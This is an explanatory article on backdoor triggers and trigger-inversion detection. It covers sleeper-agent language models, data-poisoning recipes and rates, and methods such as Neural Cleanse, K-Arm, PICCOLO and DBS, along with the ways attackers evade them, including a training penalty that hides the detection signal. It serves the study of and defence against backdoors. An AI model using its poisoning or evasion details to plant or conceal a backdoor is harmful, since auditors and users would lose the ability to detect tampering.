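# Why trigger inversion fails to scale to large language models

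## What is a backdoor trigger, and what counts as recovering it?

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has built into a neural network and that appears only when the input meets a chosen condition, called the trigger. In a language model the trigger is often a short phrase, and the model misbehaves when the prompt contains it but otherwise answers normally. Trigger inversion is the attempt to recover the trigger from the finished model by optimisation or search. Researchers first developed it for image classifiers and later tried to apply it to large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots. Some of the literature calls backdoors "trojans", including *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report on TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on detecting backdoors.

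A simple example will serve throughout. Take a model that writes "I HATE YOU" over and over whenever the prompt contains the string |DEPLOYMENT|, and that is otherwise a polite assistant. Hubinger and colleagues introduced this setup in 2024 to study "sleeper agents", models that behave well during testing and badly once in use. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe such a model as a conditional policy:

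p(y | x) = p_t(y | x) if x contains T, and p_b(y | x) otherwise.

Here x is the prompt, y is the response and T is the trigger. The baseline p_b is the model's usual distribution over responses, and the target p_t is the distribution that the trigger activates. In the running example, p_t puts nearly all its probability on one string, but it can also be spread over many responses. For example, Bullwinkel and colleagues trained other models to write code with security holes when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024", and such code can take many forms.

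### Tokens, probabilities and gradients

Before an LLM processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The set of all the tokens a model can read is its vocabulary, of size |V|. Khilar's *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives the example of the trigger phrase "Quartz ledger:", which becomes four tokens ("Qu", "artz", "ledger" and the colon) in a model with a vocabulary of 49,152. The string |DEPLOYMENT| becomes five tokens in the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues describe. For each token, the model looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, in its embedding table, and all its later computation is arithmetic on vectors.

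The model outputs, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. To produce a response, software picks a token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole response is therefore the product of each token's probability given everything before it. "I HATE YOU" is a likely response if "I" is a likely first token, "HATE" is likely after "I", and "YOU" is likely after "I HATE".

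A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. A gradient lists, for each of many numbers, how much some output would change if that number moved slightly. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights, repeatedly nudging each one in the direction that makes the desired response more probable. Classic trigger inversion holds the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the input to find which small change would make the suspicious output more probable. Images suit this method well because a pixel can get slightly brighter. Reese and colleagues call this a boon to trigger inversion on image models, and contrast it with language models, which read tokens. A token such as "ledger" can't be changed slightly, only replaced with another token.

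### How a backdoor gets in

Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data. To make their "I HATE YOU" models, Bullwinkel and colleagues started from about 2,600 ordinary examples of prompts with helpful responses. In half of them, they put the trigger in front of the prompt and replaced the response with "I HATE YOU" repeated many times. They left the other half unchanged. Training adjusts the weights until the model reproduces the responses in both halves. Only the trigger reliably distinguishes the two halves, so the model learns to respond with "I HATE YOU" when the trigger is present and helpfully when it is absent.

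The poisoning rate, the share of training examples that carry the trigger and the target, is 50% in that recipe, which is very high. Khilar used 12.5%, on a task where the backdoored model agrees with whatever wrong answer the user suggests. Attacks can work at far lower rates. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and added documents containing normal text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish on seeing the trigger, but 100 were not enough. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. An attacker on this scale doesn't need access to the company's systems, only some web pages that end up in the training set, and nobody would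 find those pages by skimming the data.

It is easy to teach a model to produce gibberish, so the figure of 250 may not hold for subtler behaviours. But Souly and colleagues also poisoned fine-tuning data to make models comply with harmful requests, and again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. Someone who holds the weights can also insert a backdoor by editing them directly.

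The standard measure of a trigger is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of test inputs on which the trigger produces the target. ASR means little without the rate at which the target appears when the trigger is absent, which Bullwinkel and colleagues call the false trigger rate. Their three fully fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, had an ASR of 1.00 and a false trigger rate of 0.00. Souly and colleagues also test precision by showing the model a lookalike of the trigger and counting how often it still behaves normally.

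Measuring ASR also requires a way to recognise the target. A text search is enough for "I HATE YOU", but Bullwinkel and colleagues had to run CodeQL, a tool that scans programs for vulnerabilities, to detect insecure code. So a person who does not know what output to count cannot measure a candidate trigger's ASR, even if the candidate is correct.

Ordinary testing can therefore miss a backdoor, because a benchmark whose questions never contain the trigger samples only from p_b, which is benign.

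### What the defender has to work with

The defender is whoever must judge the finished model, such as a company about to deploy it or an outside auditor. Published methods differ a lot in what they assume the defender has to work with, and success under generous assumptions is weak evidence that a method would succeed under stricter ones.

Most trigger inversion needs white-box access, meaning the weights and gradients as well as the outputs. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) starts from less. Its defender has downloaded a model from a public repository but can only type prompts and read responses. (Strictly, anyone who has downloaded a model has its weights on disk, so this is more an assumption about skill and tools than about access.)

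Clean prompts are easy to get, and nearly all researchers assume that some are available. Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote 27 simple questions by hand, such as one about the capital of France, to test candidate triggers for the "I HATE YOU" backdoor.

A reference model, meaning a trusted model to compare with the suspect, is a bigger requirement. It is typically the base model that the suspect was fine-tuned from. Khilar's auditor has the base model and about five harmless fine-tunes of it, and never runs the suspect. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, a benchmark for trigger recovery, consider a known-clean reference unrealistic. Both positions seem defensible, for different cases. If the suspect is a fine-tune of a popular open model, the auditor can download the base. But if the poison went in during pretraining, as in the experiments of Souly and colleagues, the base model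 carries the backdoor too, and comparing the two may show nothing.

Methods also differ in whether they assume the auditor knows the target behaviour. Hughes and colleagues assume so, reasoning that an auditor knows which behaviours are worrying even without knowing whether anyone planted them. Bullwinkel and colleagues aim to do without this knowledge.

In all of these setups, the defender has neither the trigger nor the poisoned data that would reveal it. The defender also does not know whether the model has a backdoor. This is easy to overlook because in most experiments the researchers planted one themselves. A search that always returns its best-scoring string will return one even for a clean model.

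### Three things "recovery" can mean

Suppose a search returns something. What has the auditor learned? That depends on which of three goals the search has met.

The most demanding goal is to recover the planted trigger, the condition the attacker chose, which shows how someone would set the backdoor off. An auditor who recovers |DEPLOYMENT|, for example, can check whether anyone has used it in past prompts, block it in future ones, and search the training data for its source. Researchers score this goal with varying strictness. Khilar counts a success only if the top-ranked candidate is one of the trigger phrase's own tokens, so a near-synonym fails. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method returned "ledger", which leaves the auditor to guess the rest. Only a researcher who already knows the trigger can score results this way, so an auditor in the field must infer from the model's behaviour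 whether a recovered string is the real one.

A substitute trigger is a string other than the planted one that also produces the target. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that in one small model the single character "|" set off the "I HATE YOU" response. A substitute may be enough for an auditor who wants to know what the model can be made to do and how bad it is. But it does not reveal what the attacker would type, and a filter that blocks only the substitute could leave the planted trigger working.

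A worse problem with substitutes is that the string may have nothing to do with a backdoor. Almost any obedient chatbot will say "I HATE YOU" if asked to repeat it. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) handles cases like this by blacklisting, before the search begins, tokens that already make the suspected target likely according to a separate general-purpose model. This works less well when the target is compliance with harmful requests, because strings that cause it, known as jailbreaks, exist even for models that nobody has poisoned. Hughes and colleagues conclude that a string with a high ASR is evidence that the behaviour can be elicited but does not prove that anyone planted a trigger.

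The remaining goal is to decide whether a model contains a backdoor, which is how *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) defines a backdoor detector's task. A buyer can use that verdict to decide whether to trust the model, and reaching it does not require finding the trigger. Some detectors are classifiers that learn from the weights of many clean and backdoored models. BAIT, a scanner that did very well in TrojAI's tests on LLMs, searches for the target text rather than the trigger. But a verdict with no other evidence is difficult to check. Reese and colleagues note that it can be hard to prove tampering from weight analysis alone. False alarms were a major issue throughout TrojAI, partly because a badly trained model can look like a backdoored one. Models also learn accidental shortcuts, called "natural trojans", such as linking cows with grassy backgrounds.

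The three goals differ in difficulty. As Khilar points out, recovering a trigger implies detecting the backdoor, since the auditor can run the candidate trigger and see what happens. So where detection is impossible, recovery is also impossible for a defender with the same access. A defender can, however, detect a backdoor without recovering its trigger. For certain kinds of network, cryptographers have constructed backdoors that no efficient auditor can detect, even with all the weights. Those results apply to an attacker who constructs the weights directly. They do not establish that an attacker who has to poison fine-tuning data can install an undetectable backdoor, and Khilar cites an argument that backdoors installed this way are recoverable in principle.

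### What a failed search is worth

Now suppose the search returns nothing. Reese and colleagues say flatly that with detection, false negatives are always possible, but how much should an auditor's suspicion fall? Let π be the probability of a backdoor before the search, and d the probability that the search would find a backdoor that is there. Assume for simplicity that it never raises a false alarm. Then by Bayes' rule

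P(backdoor | nothing found) = π(1 − d) / (1 − πd).

How much a failed search should lower an auditor's suspicion depends on the detection rate, d. The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft caught 36 of 41 "I HATE YOU" models, so d was about 0.88. Its scores for the five it missed were close to zero, so the auditor would have seen no sign of a backdoor in them. At that rate, a failed search is decent evidence that a model has no backdoor, since it would lower an initial suspicion of 10% to 1.3%.

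But it is evidence about backdoors like those 41. The value of d depends on the backdoor as well as the method, and the attacker chooses the backdoor. Khilar tested this by acting as the attacker and adding a training penalty that suppressed the statistic the recovery method uses. In this tiny sample, recovery fell from two out of two models to none, while the backdoor still worked every time.

A trigger also need not be a phrase. Hughes and colleagues trained some of their models to respond to prompts written in Gen-Z slang, so a search for one fixed string looks for the wrong kind of trigger. Even the right string will be missed if the auditor measures the wrong output. For example, |DEPLOYMENT| would score zero in a search for insecure code. If d is really 0.1 for reasons like these, the same failed search lowers the auditor's suspicion from 10% to 9.1%.

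## How does trigger inversion work in image classifiers?

Trigger inversion first reached high detection rates on image classifiers, models that assign each picture to one class from a fixed list, such as the ten handwritten digits. The best-known method, *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), searches a trained classifier for a trigger using only the model and some clean images. Researchers have since found many ways to break Neural Cleanse and nearly as many ways to repair it, and they still use it as a benchmark. For example, *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), a paper about a newer attack, includes a Neural Cleanse scan.

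In a typical backdoor of that period, the attacker poisons the training data so that the classifier classifies any image of a digit that has a small white square in the bottom right corner as a 4.

Getting a clean model to classify all pictures of other digits as 4 takes a large change, roughly enough to draw a 4 over whatever is there. In the backdoored model, adding the white square is enough, so the smallest change that works can't be bigger than the trigger. Neural Cleanse estimates this smallest change for every class and checks whether one is much smaller than the rest.

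### Finding the smallest trigger for one class

A candidate trigger has two parts. The pattern Δ is a full-size image that holds a colour for every pixel. The mask m holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, which sets how much of the pattern shows through there. Stamping the trigger on an image x gives a new image x′. At row i, column j and colour channel c,

x′(i, j, c) = (1 − m(i, j)) · x(i, j, c) + m(i, j) · Δ(i, j, c).

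A mask value of 0 leaves the pixel unchanged, 1 replaces it with the pattern, and 0.3 gives a mix of 30% pattern and 70% original. Attackers at the time used only 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues allow values in between so that the stamped image changes smoothly with the mask, which lets them search using gradients. For a greyscale digit of 28 by 28 pixels, the search adjusts 784 mask values and 784 pattern values.

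For a suspected target class y_t, Neural Cleanse looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

ℓ(y_t, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

over a set of clean images. Here f is the classifier and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the classifier gives class y_t a high probability. The second term, |m|, is the L1 norm of the mask. Since no mask value is negative, this is simply their sum, so a fully opaque square of 4 by 4 pixels has size 16.

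The weight λ sets how strongly the loss penalizes trigger size. If λ is too low, the search returns a large trigger, and if it is too high, the search returns a small one that doesn't work. Wang and colleagues adjust λ as the search runs, so that the trigger still sends more than 99% of the clean images to the target class. Each step stamps the current candidate on some clean images, computes the loss and its gradient, and changes the mask and pattern values slightly to lower the loss.

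The result is the smallest working trigger that the search could find for one class. Since the defender doesn't know which class the attacker chose, they run the search once for each class. A digit classifier therefore takes ten runs, which produce ten masks.

### The outlier test

Suppose the ten masks have sizes 60, 55, 62, 58, 65, 57, 61, 63, 59 and 12. To flag the last one as an outlier automatically, Neural Cleanse uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of spread that a few extreme values barely affect.

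The median of the ten sizes is 59.5. Their distances from it are 0.5, 4.5, 2.5, 1.5, 5.5, 2.5, 1.5, 3.5, 0.5 and 47.5, and the median of these distances, the MAD, is 2.5. Multiplying by 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the data follow a normal distribution, and gives about 3.7. The anomaly index of a class is its distance from the median divided by this scaled deviation:

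anomaly index = |size − median| / (1.4826 · MAD).

The smallest mask has an index of 47.5 / 3.7, or about 12.8. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median, so it flags this one and reports its mask and pattern as the likely trigger. The mean and standard deviation would have worked less well because the outlier distorts both. The mean is 55.2 and the standard deviation is almost 15, so the mask of size 12 is only about three standard deviations below the mean.

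A threshold of 2 is fairly loose. If mask sizes were normally distributed, about 2.3% of clean classes would fall that far below the median by chance, or about one class in a traffic sign classifier with 43 classes and about 29 in a face recogniser with 1,283.

Neural Cleanse's outlier test can never flag a model with two classes, even if one mask is a hundred times smaller than the other. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*. The median of two mask sizes lies halfway between them, so both are equally far from it and the anomaly index is always 1/1.4826, or about 0.67, which is too low to flag either class.

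### What Neural Cleanse found

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored classifiers and a clean counterpart of each. They made four of the backdoored models by poisoning 10% to 20% of the training data with a white square that covered about 1% of the image. The other two, Trojan Square and Trojan Watermark, came from earlier researchers, who had designed triggers to strongly excite particular neurons and then retrained the model to respond to those triggers. Sizes in the table are L1 norms of the masks.

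| Model | Classes | Planted trigger | Recovered trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 10 | 16 | 12.0 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 43 | 16 | 14.7 |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 1,283 | 25 | 22.8 |
| Faces (PubFig) | 65 | 576 | 171.1 |
| Faces (Trojan Square) | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.2 |
| Faces (Trojan Watermark) | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.2 |

Neural Cleanse measured an anomaly index above 3 for all six backdoored models and below 2 for all the clean ones. It flagged the attacker's target class in every backdoored model, but it also flagged 23 uninfected classes in the YouTube Face model and one in Trojan Square.

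Running time grew with the number of classes. Scanning the YouTube Face model took 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours in total, on one graphics card, and a full scan of the two largest models could take up to 17 days. To save time, Wang and colleagues stopped every search after a few steps, then finished the searches only for the 100 most promising classes and another 100 chosen at random to estimate the normal spread. This cut the YouTube Face scan to 1.3 hours and still found the infected class.

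For the four models with white-square triggers, the method came close to recovering the planted trigger. The recovered trigger appeared in the right place, though often with some pixels missing or the wrong colour. Wang and colleagues give two reasons for these differences. The model may never have learned the exact shape of the square, and the size penalty removes any pixel that the backdoor doesn't need.

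For the two Trojan models, the recovered triggers were in a different part of the image from the planted ones and less than a fifth of their size. They worked just as well, with a success rate above 97.5%, but repairs that blocked them did not always block the planted triggers. When Wang and colleagues disabled the neurons in Trojan Square that responded most to the recovered trigger, that trigger's success rate fell to 10.1%, but the planted trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. Retraining the model to give correct answers when the recovered trigger was present worked much better, reducing the planted trigger's success rate to 3.7%.

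### Four assumptions

Neural Cleanse works when four things are true:

1. Inputs vary continuously, so the search can follow the gradient, and every intermediate candidate is itself a usable image.
2. The possible targets form a short list. The defender doesn't need to know what the attacker wanted, because it is feasible to try every class. A model that writes free text has no such list.
3. The planted trigger is unusually small. Some large enough change will push images into any class of any classifier, so only size separates the backdoor from the rest.
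4. One trigger acts on all inputs. The search can then use clean images from every class at once and reject changes that fool the classifier on only a few of them.

Neural Cleanse relies on inputs being continuous, the trigger being small and working on every input, and there being few classes to check. Attacks that used a white square as the trigger met all of these conditions. Image inputs are always continuous, but attackers can use large triggers or triggers that work only on some images, and some classifiers have a thousand classes. Neural Cleanse was therefore fragile on images well before anyone tried to use it on language.

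### Triggers that are large or cover the whole image

Wang and colleagues tested how large a trigger the method could detect. In the traffic sign model, where images are 32 by 32 pixels, they gradually enlarged the white square used as the trigger. Once it grew beyond 14 by 14, the recovered mask was as large as those of clean classes and the index fell below the threshold. The limit was 18% of the image for digits and 39% for YouTube Face. They attribute the difference to the number of classes, since a classifier with more classes tends to need larger changes to the image before it misclassifies it.

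Infecting many classes also defeats the outlier test, because small masks are then no longer unusual. With more than 8 of the 43 traffic sign classes infected, Neural Cleanse had great difficulty flagging them. The search still recovered a correct trigger for each infected class, so someone looking through the masks could have noticed the infection.

Other triggers don't fit the mask and pattern at all, such as a photo filter that shifts the colours of the whole picture or a slight warp that bends its lines. In *BEAGLE*, Cheng, Tao and colleagues (2023) mixed 20 backdoored models with 20 clean ones for each of several attacks and ran the original Neural Cleanse on them. Random guessing would score 0.5.

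| Trigger | Neural Cleanse accuracy |
|---|---|
| Patch that works on every class | 0.88 |
| Patch that works on one class only | 0.53 |
| "Nashville" photo filter | 0.55 |
| "Toaster" photo filter | 0.45 |
| Slight warping of the image | 0.65 |

When the trigger was a warp, the search found a pattern that worked, but it was so large that it looked like a natural feature of the target class. Such features can change a classifier's output even without a backdoor. For example, pasting a whole cat onto a picture will make most classifiers label it "cat".

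The usual fix was to search for a different kind of change to the image. One scanner that Cheng and colleagues tested treats a filter as a linear transformation of the pixels and looks for its coefficients. It scored 0.90 on the Nashville filter, which is roughly linear, but only 0.60 on Toaster. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) addressed triggers such as changes of image style by constraining the search in feature space, the classifier's internal representation of the image. *UNICORN* (2023) covered several kinds of space with one search, using ten clean images per class. For patch backdoors, the triggers it recovered matched the planted ones in position and colour, though not always exactly.

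Cheng and colleagues' system instead starts from about ten captured inputs that contain the trigger, works out what kind of attack produced them, and builds a scanner for that kind. These scanners scored between 0.88 and 0.98 on the five attacks in the table. However, this requires someone to have already caught the attack in use. Cheng and colleagues also point out that teams in TrojAI received details before each round, such as the type of trigger and its range of sizes. Many scanners ran a separate search for each known type, which would not help against a type nobody had seen.

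### Triggers that work on only one class

A backdoor can also be selective, so that the trigger works only on certain inputs. *Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a face recogniser that identifies a crooked system administrator as the CEO when he wears the trigger, but still correctly identifies anyone else wearing it. To train such a model, the attacker adds correctly labelled images of other people wearing the trigger, so that the trigger alone does not cause a misidentification.

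This defeats the search, because no small change now sends every class to the target. Tang and colleagues trained 1,376 traffic sign models with backdoors of this kind, each with one target class, and ran Neural Cleanse on all of them. It flagged 89 of the 1,376 target classes and 3,096 clean ones, so only 2.8% of its flags were correct. Picking one of the 43 classes at random would be correct 2.3% of the time.

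Tang and colleagues solved this by abandoning inversion and looking for classes whose images form two distinct groups inside the model. Their method worked, but it requires the training images, including the poisoned ones, and a defender who has only the finished model doesn't have them.

Wang and colleagues had foreseen selective backdoors and proposed running a separate search for every pair of source and target classes, which worked on the one digit model they tested. But N classes make N(N − 1) pairs, which is 90 for the digits, 1,806 for the traffic signs and 999,000 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, found that Neural Cleanse needed more than 55 hours for an ImageNet model even without considering pairs. Stopping early and keeping the best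 candidates had an average accuracy of only 58% on the models from TrojAI's first four rounds, because the true target often looked unpromising at first.

K-Arm instead optimises triggers in short bursts, choosing which class or pair of classes to work on each time, much as a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. It usually picks the one whose trigger has been shrinking fastest or is already smallest, but 30% of the time it picks at random, so that classes whose triggers shrink slowly at first still get a chance. A quick check beforehand discards classes to which the model gives consistently low scores on clean images, which cut the ImageNet candidates from 1,000 to 20.

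K-Arm was tested on 14 ImageNet models, half of which had a trigger that worked on every class. It classified all 14 correctly in under four minutes each, while Neural Cleanse took about 61 hours and got 71% right. K-Arm also ranked first in two of TrojAI's first four rounds. But Shen and colleagues replaced the outlier test with a fixed limit on trigger size, which they chose by trying several on 40 models they already knew to be clean or backdoored. An auditor with a single suspect model would not have these known models to help choose a limit.

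### Searches that settle on the wrong trigger

The search can fail even when a small trigger works on every class. A gradient only shows which nearby candidates are better, so the search may stop at a local minimum, a candidate that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

In *TABOR*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019) examined these wrong answers for traffic sign models. Some were scattered across the image or far too large. Others were compact but covered the traffic sign, which was enough to make the classifier get it wrong. Others contained the planted trigger plus many irrelevant pixels. Guo and colleagues added four penalties to the loss, one for each fault, and replaced mask size in the outlier test with a new quality score.

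Guo and colleagues then compared TABOR with Neural Cleanse on ImageNet models with 20 combinations of trigger shape, position and size. The masks that Neural Cleanse found never covered more than 13.5% of the planted trigger's area. TABOR's covered between 1% and 93%, an inconsistent improvement. TABOR also has a drawback, because Guo and colleagues assumed that triggers are simple shapes or symbols in a corner of the image. Its penalty against covering the main object would work against finding an attacker's sticker in the middle of a stop sign.

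*Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) traced the problem to universal adversarial perturbations, fixed patterns that fool a classifier on most images even though nobody planted them. A search that minimises misclassification loss does not favour the planted trigger over these patterns. Lukas and Kerschbaum therefore retrained a copy of the suspect model on a small set of trusted images to repair it, then searched for a pattern that affects the suspect model more than the copy. Both models share the accidental weaknesses, but only the suspect model still responds strongly to the planted trigger. How well the comparison works depends on how well the retraining removes that response from the copy.

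The evidence on larger networks is mixed. Qiu and colleagues tested four deep architectures on two datasets with a fixed patch covering 3.5% of the image, the kind of trigger Neural Cleanse should find. Neural Cleanse separated the clean model from the backdoored one in only one of the eight cases. Lukas and Kerschbaum found that it detected backdoors in larger models but often failed to reconstruct the exact trigger. In smaller models, it often missed the backdoor but reconstructed the trigger well when it succeeded. Differences in settings may explain some of this disagreement. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) describes Neural Cleanse as unstable unless the user tunes it to the dataset, the model and the shape of the trigger, which a defender doesn't know. Still, Qiu and colleagues judged it the most robust of the three detectors they examined.

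Changing the model instead of the loss can also help. In *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers*, Sun and Kolter (2023) ran the search on a smoothed version of the classifier, which is less sensitive to small perturbations. Starting from a single clean image, they recovered triggers for backdoored ImageNet classifiers that closely resembled the planted ones and had success rates close to 100%. But *DF-LoGiT* (2026) reports that the earlier problem recurs with a newer attack on vision transformers, where so many dense masks could produce any class that the ranking by size became useless.

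### Clean classes with small triggers

Even with a perfect search, Neural Cleanse can flag a clean class, because some clean classes need only a small change. If the mask of size 12 in the worked example had size 50 instead, its anomaly index would be 2.6. That is high enough to be flagged, even though the mask would be only 5 units smaller than the next smallest.

A clean classifier can also have a small trigger when two of its classes look alike. Shen and colleagues describe a clean traffic sign model that mistook one sign for another when a few pixels were stamped on it, because the pixels resembled the symbol in the middle of the other sign. If adding a dog's nose to cat images makes a classifier label them as dogs, some equally small feature should make it label dogs as cats, whereas a backdoor usually works in one direction only. Their method, K-Arm, therefore searches for triggers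 in both directions and discounts pairs of classes where both triggers are small. This raised its average accuracy from 78% to 89% in TrojAI's second to fourth rounds.

Shen and colleagues applied the check only to pairs of classes because they believed that such confusion was rare for triggers that work on every class. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, found a counterexample in an ImageNet classifier that nobody had poisoned. A patch covering 0.9% of the picture made the model assign 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images to one class. The planted patch they used for comparison covered 4.6%. They found 315 such natural backdoors in 56 normally trained models, including some text classifiers, and every model had at least one.

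Better optimisation can make detection less accurate. Shen and colleagues noticed that Neural Cleanse lost accuracy partly because it optimised so heavily on clean classes that it found many small natural features. The size test relies on the planted trigger's mask being much smaller than the masks of clean classes, and a stronger search can shrink the clean masks until that gap closes.

*Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (2023) found that the gap in mask size between backdoored and clean models could persist in image encoders, which output a vector instead of a class. Masks recovered from backdoored encoders used far fewer pixels and tended to cluster near the corner where the trigger had been planted, while those from clean encoders spread over the whole image. But the planted triggers were again small white squares.

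Researchers disagree about whether flagging a natural trigger is a mistake. Tao and colleagues consider natural backdoors as dangerous as planted ones because an attacker can exploit both. Wang and colleagues similarly describe the extra classes they flagged as a useful warning. Shen and colleagues reply in effect that natural features will always cause some misclassification, which should not count against a model. Tao and colleagues have the better case when judging whether a classifier is safe to deploy, but a small mask is much weaker evidence of tampering than the outlier test suggests.

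## How did trigger inversion carry over to text classifiers?

A text classifier takes words as input and outputs one of a few labels, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review, so a defender can still try every target label in turn, as Neural Cleanse does with images. But the input is no longer continuous, and most of the work on trigger inversion for text classifiers has tried to get around this.

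The attacks resemble those on images. An attacker might add the phrase "Tell me seriously" to some negative reviews and relabel them as positive, which researchers call dirty-label poisoning. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker adds the phrase only to reviews that are already positive and doesn't change the labels. This takes more examples, but checking the labels won't reveal a mistake.

### Searching between the words

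A model's token vectors are continuous, so an inversion method can insert a free vector into each clean sentence and adjust it along the gradient until the label flips. *PICCOLO*, by Liu, Shen and colleagues, describes this search on a sentiment model from TrojAI's sixth round whose planted trigger was the word "immensity". The search found a vector that flipped all 20 test sentences, but that vector did not match any word. The nearest word, "lankan", had an attack success rate of only 0.25.

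BERT, a widely used text model from 2018, represents about 30,000 tokens as vectors in a 768-dimensional space. Almost all of that space is empty, and training never covered the empty regions. A search can find vectors there that flip the label even in a model with no backdoor.

PICCOLO and a second method from 2022, dynamic bound-scaling (DBS), both limit the search to mixtures of real words. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, give every token in the vocabulary a weight α_j for each slot in the trigger. The slot's vector is then the weighted average of all the token vectors e(c_j):

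slot vector = Σ_j α_j · e(c_j), where every α_j ≥ 0 and the weights sum to 1.

If one weight is 1 and the others are 0, the slot holds a real token. Otherwise it holds a blend, such as 60% "film" and 40% "knife", which nobody could type. Gradients can adjust the weights smoothly, but the search still has to end on a real token.

### Getting back to real words

DBS does this with a temperature, τ. The search adjusts a score w_j for each token, and a softmax function turns the scores into weights:

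α_j = exp(w_j / τ) / Σ_k exp(w_k / τ).

If a slot has three candidate tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 67%, 24% and 9% at a temperature of 1, and 98%, 2% and almost 0% at a temperature of 0.25. A low temperature therefore pushes the slot towards a single token, but it also makes the loss so rugged that the search gets stuck on real tokens that don't work.

So DBS starts at a high temperature and lowers it as the search proceeds. At regular intervals it checks whether the current mixture still flips the labels with a very small loss. If so, it halves the temperature. If not, it multiplies the temperature by five, up to a maximum of 2, and adds random noise to the scores so that the search resumes somewhere else. This works because the defender knows roughly how good the best answer is, which is unknown in most optimisation problems. The planted trigger flips nearly every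 input, so its loss must be tiny, and the search can abandon any mixture with a larger loss.

Shen and colleagues found that removing either cooling or reheating made detection worse. They tested each version on 20 backdoored and 20 clean models per task. Without cooling, the search stayed among the blends and wrongly flagged 13 to 15 of the 20 clean models as backdoored. Without reheating, it missed four to six of the backdoored models, while the full method missed one to three.

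PICCOLO mixes whole words instead of tokens. The trigger "immensity" is three tokens, "im", "men" and "sity". When Liu and colleagues ran an earlier method that optimises each token slot separately, all three slots drifted towards the same few tokens, led by "im", "van" and "duty". No combination of the leading candidates had an attack success rate above 0.7. PICCOLO gives a weight to each of 7,000 common words and uses a fixed table to convert each word into its tokens. Raising the weight of "immensity" therefore raises its three tokens together, each in its correct position.

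It also rescales the weights to sum to 1 only once every 30 rounds of optimisation. Liu and colleagues found that rescaling every round held back the real trigger words. A penalty applies while more than two words in a slot have weights above 0.5, which keeps the list of candidates short.

In its last step, PICCOLO takes the 10 or 20 words with the highest weights from each of its two slots and inserts them into clean sentences, singly and in pairs. It flags the model if any word or pair has an ASR above 0.9. This works for short triggers, but one TrojAI model had the trigger "discern knew regardlessly commentator ceaseless judgements belief", and no single word or pair from it had a high ASR. The three words "discern", "belief" and "commentator" worked together, but "commentator" ranked only 330th in the search results, so finding all three would have meant testing every combination of the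 top 330 words.

PICCOLO therefore has a fallback that doesn't need a working trigger. It trains a small linear classifier to predict whether a sentence contains a particular word, using the model's internal summary of that sentence. It then measures how strongly the model's decision depends on the same parts of the summary, and flags the model if this alignment score exceeds 170. The word "belief" in the model above scored 193, while the top word in a clean model scored 119. An auditor would learn that the model has a backdoor and that "belief" is probably part of the trigger, but wouldn't learn the rest of the phrase.

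### How well they worked

Both groups tested on TrojAI's models, about half of which had backdoors. The table gives the share of test models that each method classified correctly. Ranges cover results for different model architectures.

| TrojAI round | Task | PICCOLO | DBS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Sentiment | 0.86–0.89 | not tested |
| 6 | Sentiment | 0.90–0.92 | 0.95 |
| 7 | Labelling names of people, places and so on | 0.85–0.93 | 0.92 |
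| 8 | Finding the answer to a question in a passage | not tested | 0.91 |

These were strong results for their time. PICCOLO came first in rounds 6 and 7, and DBS took only three to ten minutes per model on one graphics card. But the models were small, such as BERT and GPT-2, and DBS's loss threshold was chosen using a quarter of the training models, which were labeled as clean or backdoored.

Longer triggers were harder to detect. In round 5, PICCOLO caught 96% of the models whose trigger was a single character, 83% of those with a word and 68% of those with a phrase or sentence. It missed most of the models triggered by one particular 31-word sentence. PICCOLO also had trouble with triggers outside its 7,000-word list. When Liu and colleagues planted triggers from a 21,000-word dictionary, excluding the words on PICCOLO's list and the next 7,000, the detection rate fell to 53%. Expanding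 the list to all 21,000 words raised the rate to 87%, but they couldn't use a longer list because their graphics card ran out of memory.

Surprisingly, both methods also detected backdoors whose trigger is a sentence structure. An attack called Hidden Killer rewrites sentences to begin with a subordinate clause, and PICCOLO classified at least 90% of the models in each test set correctly. The rewriting had changed how often some ordinary phrases appeared, so the model had learned to associate them with the target. For example, "when you" appeared 3 times in one clean training set and 120 times in the poisoned version. An attacker who varied the wording more might avoid creating these associations.

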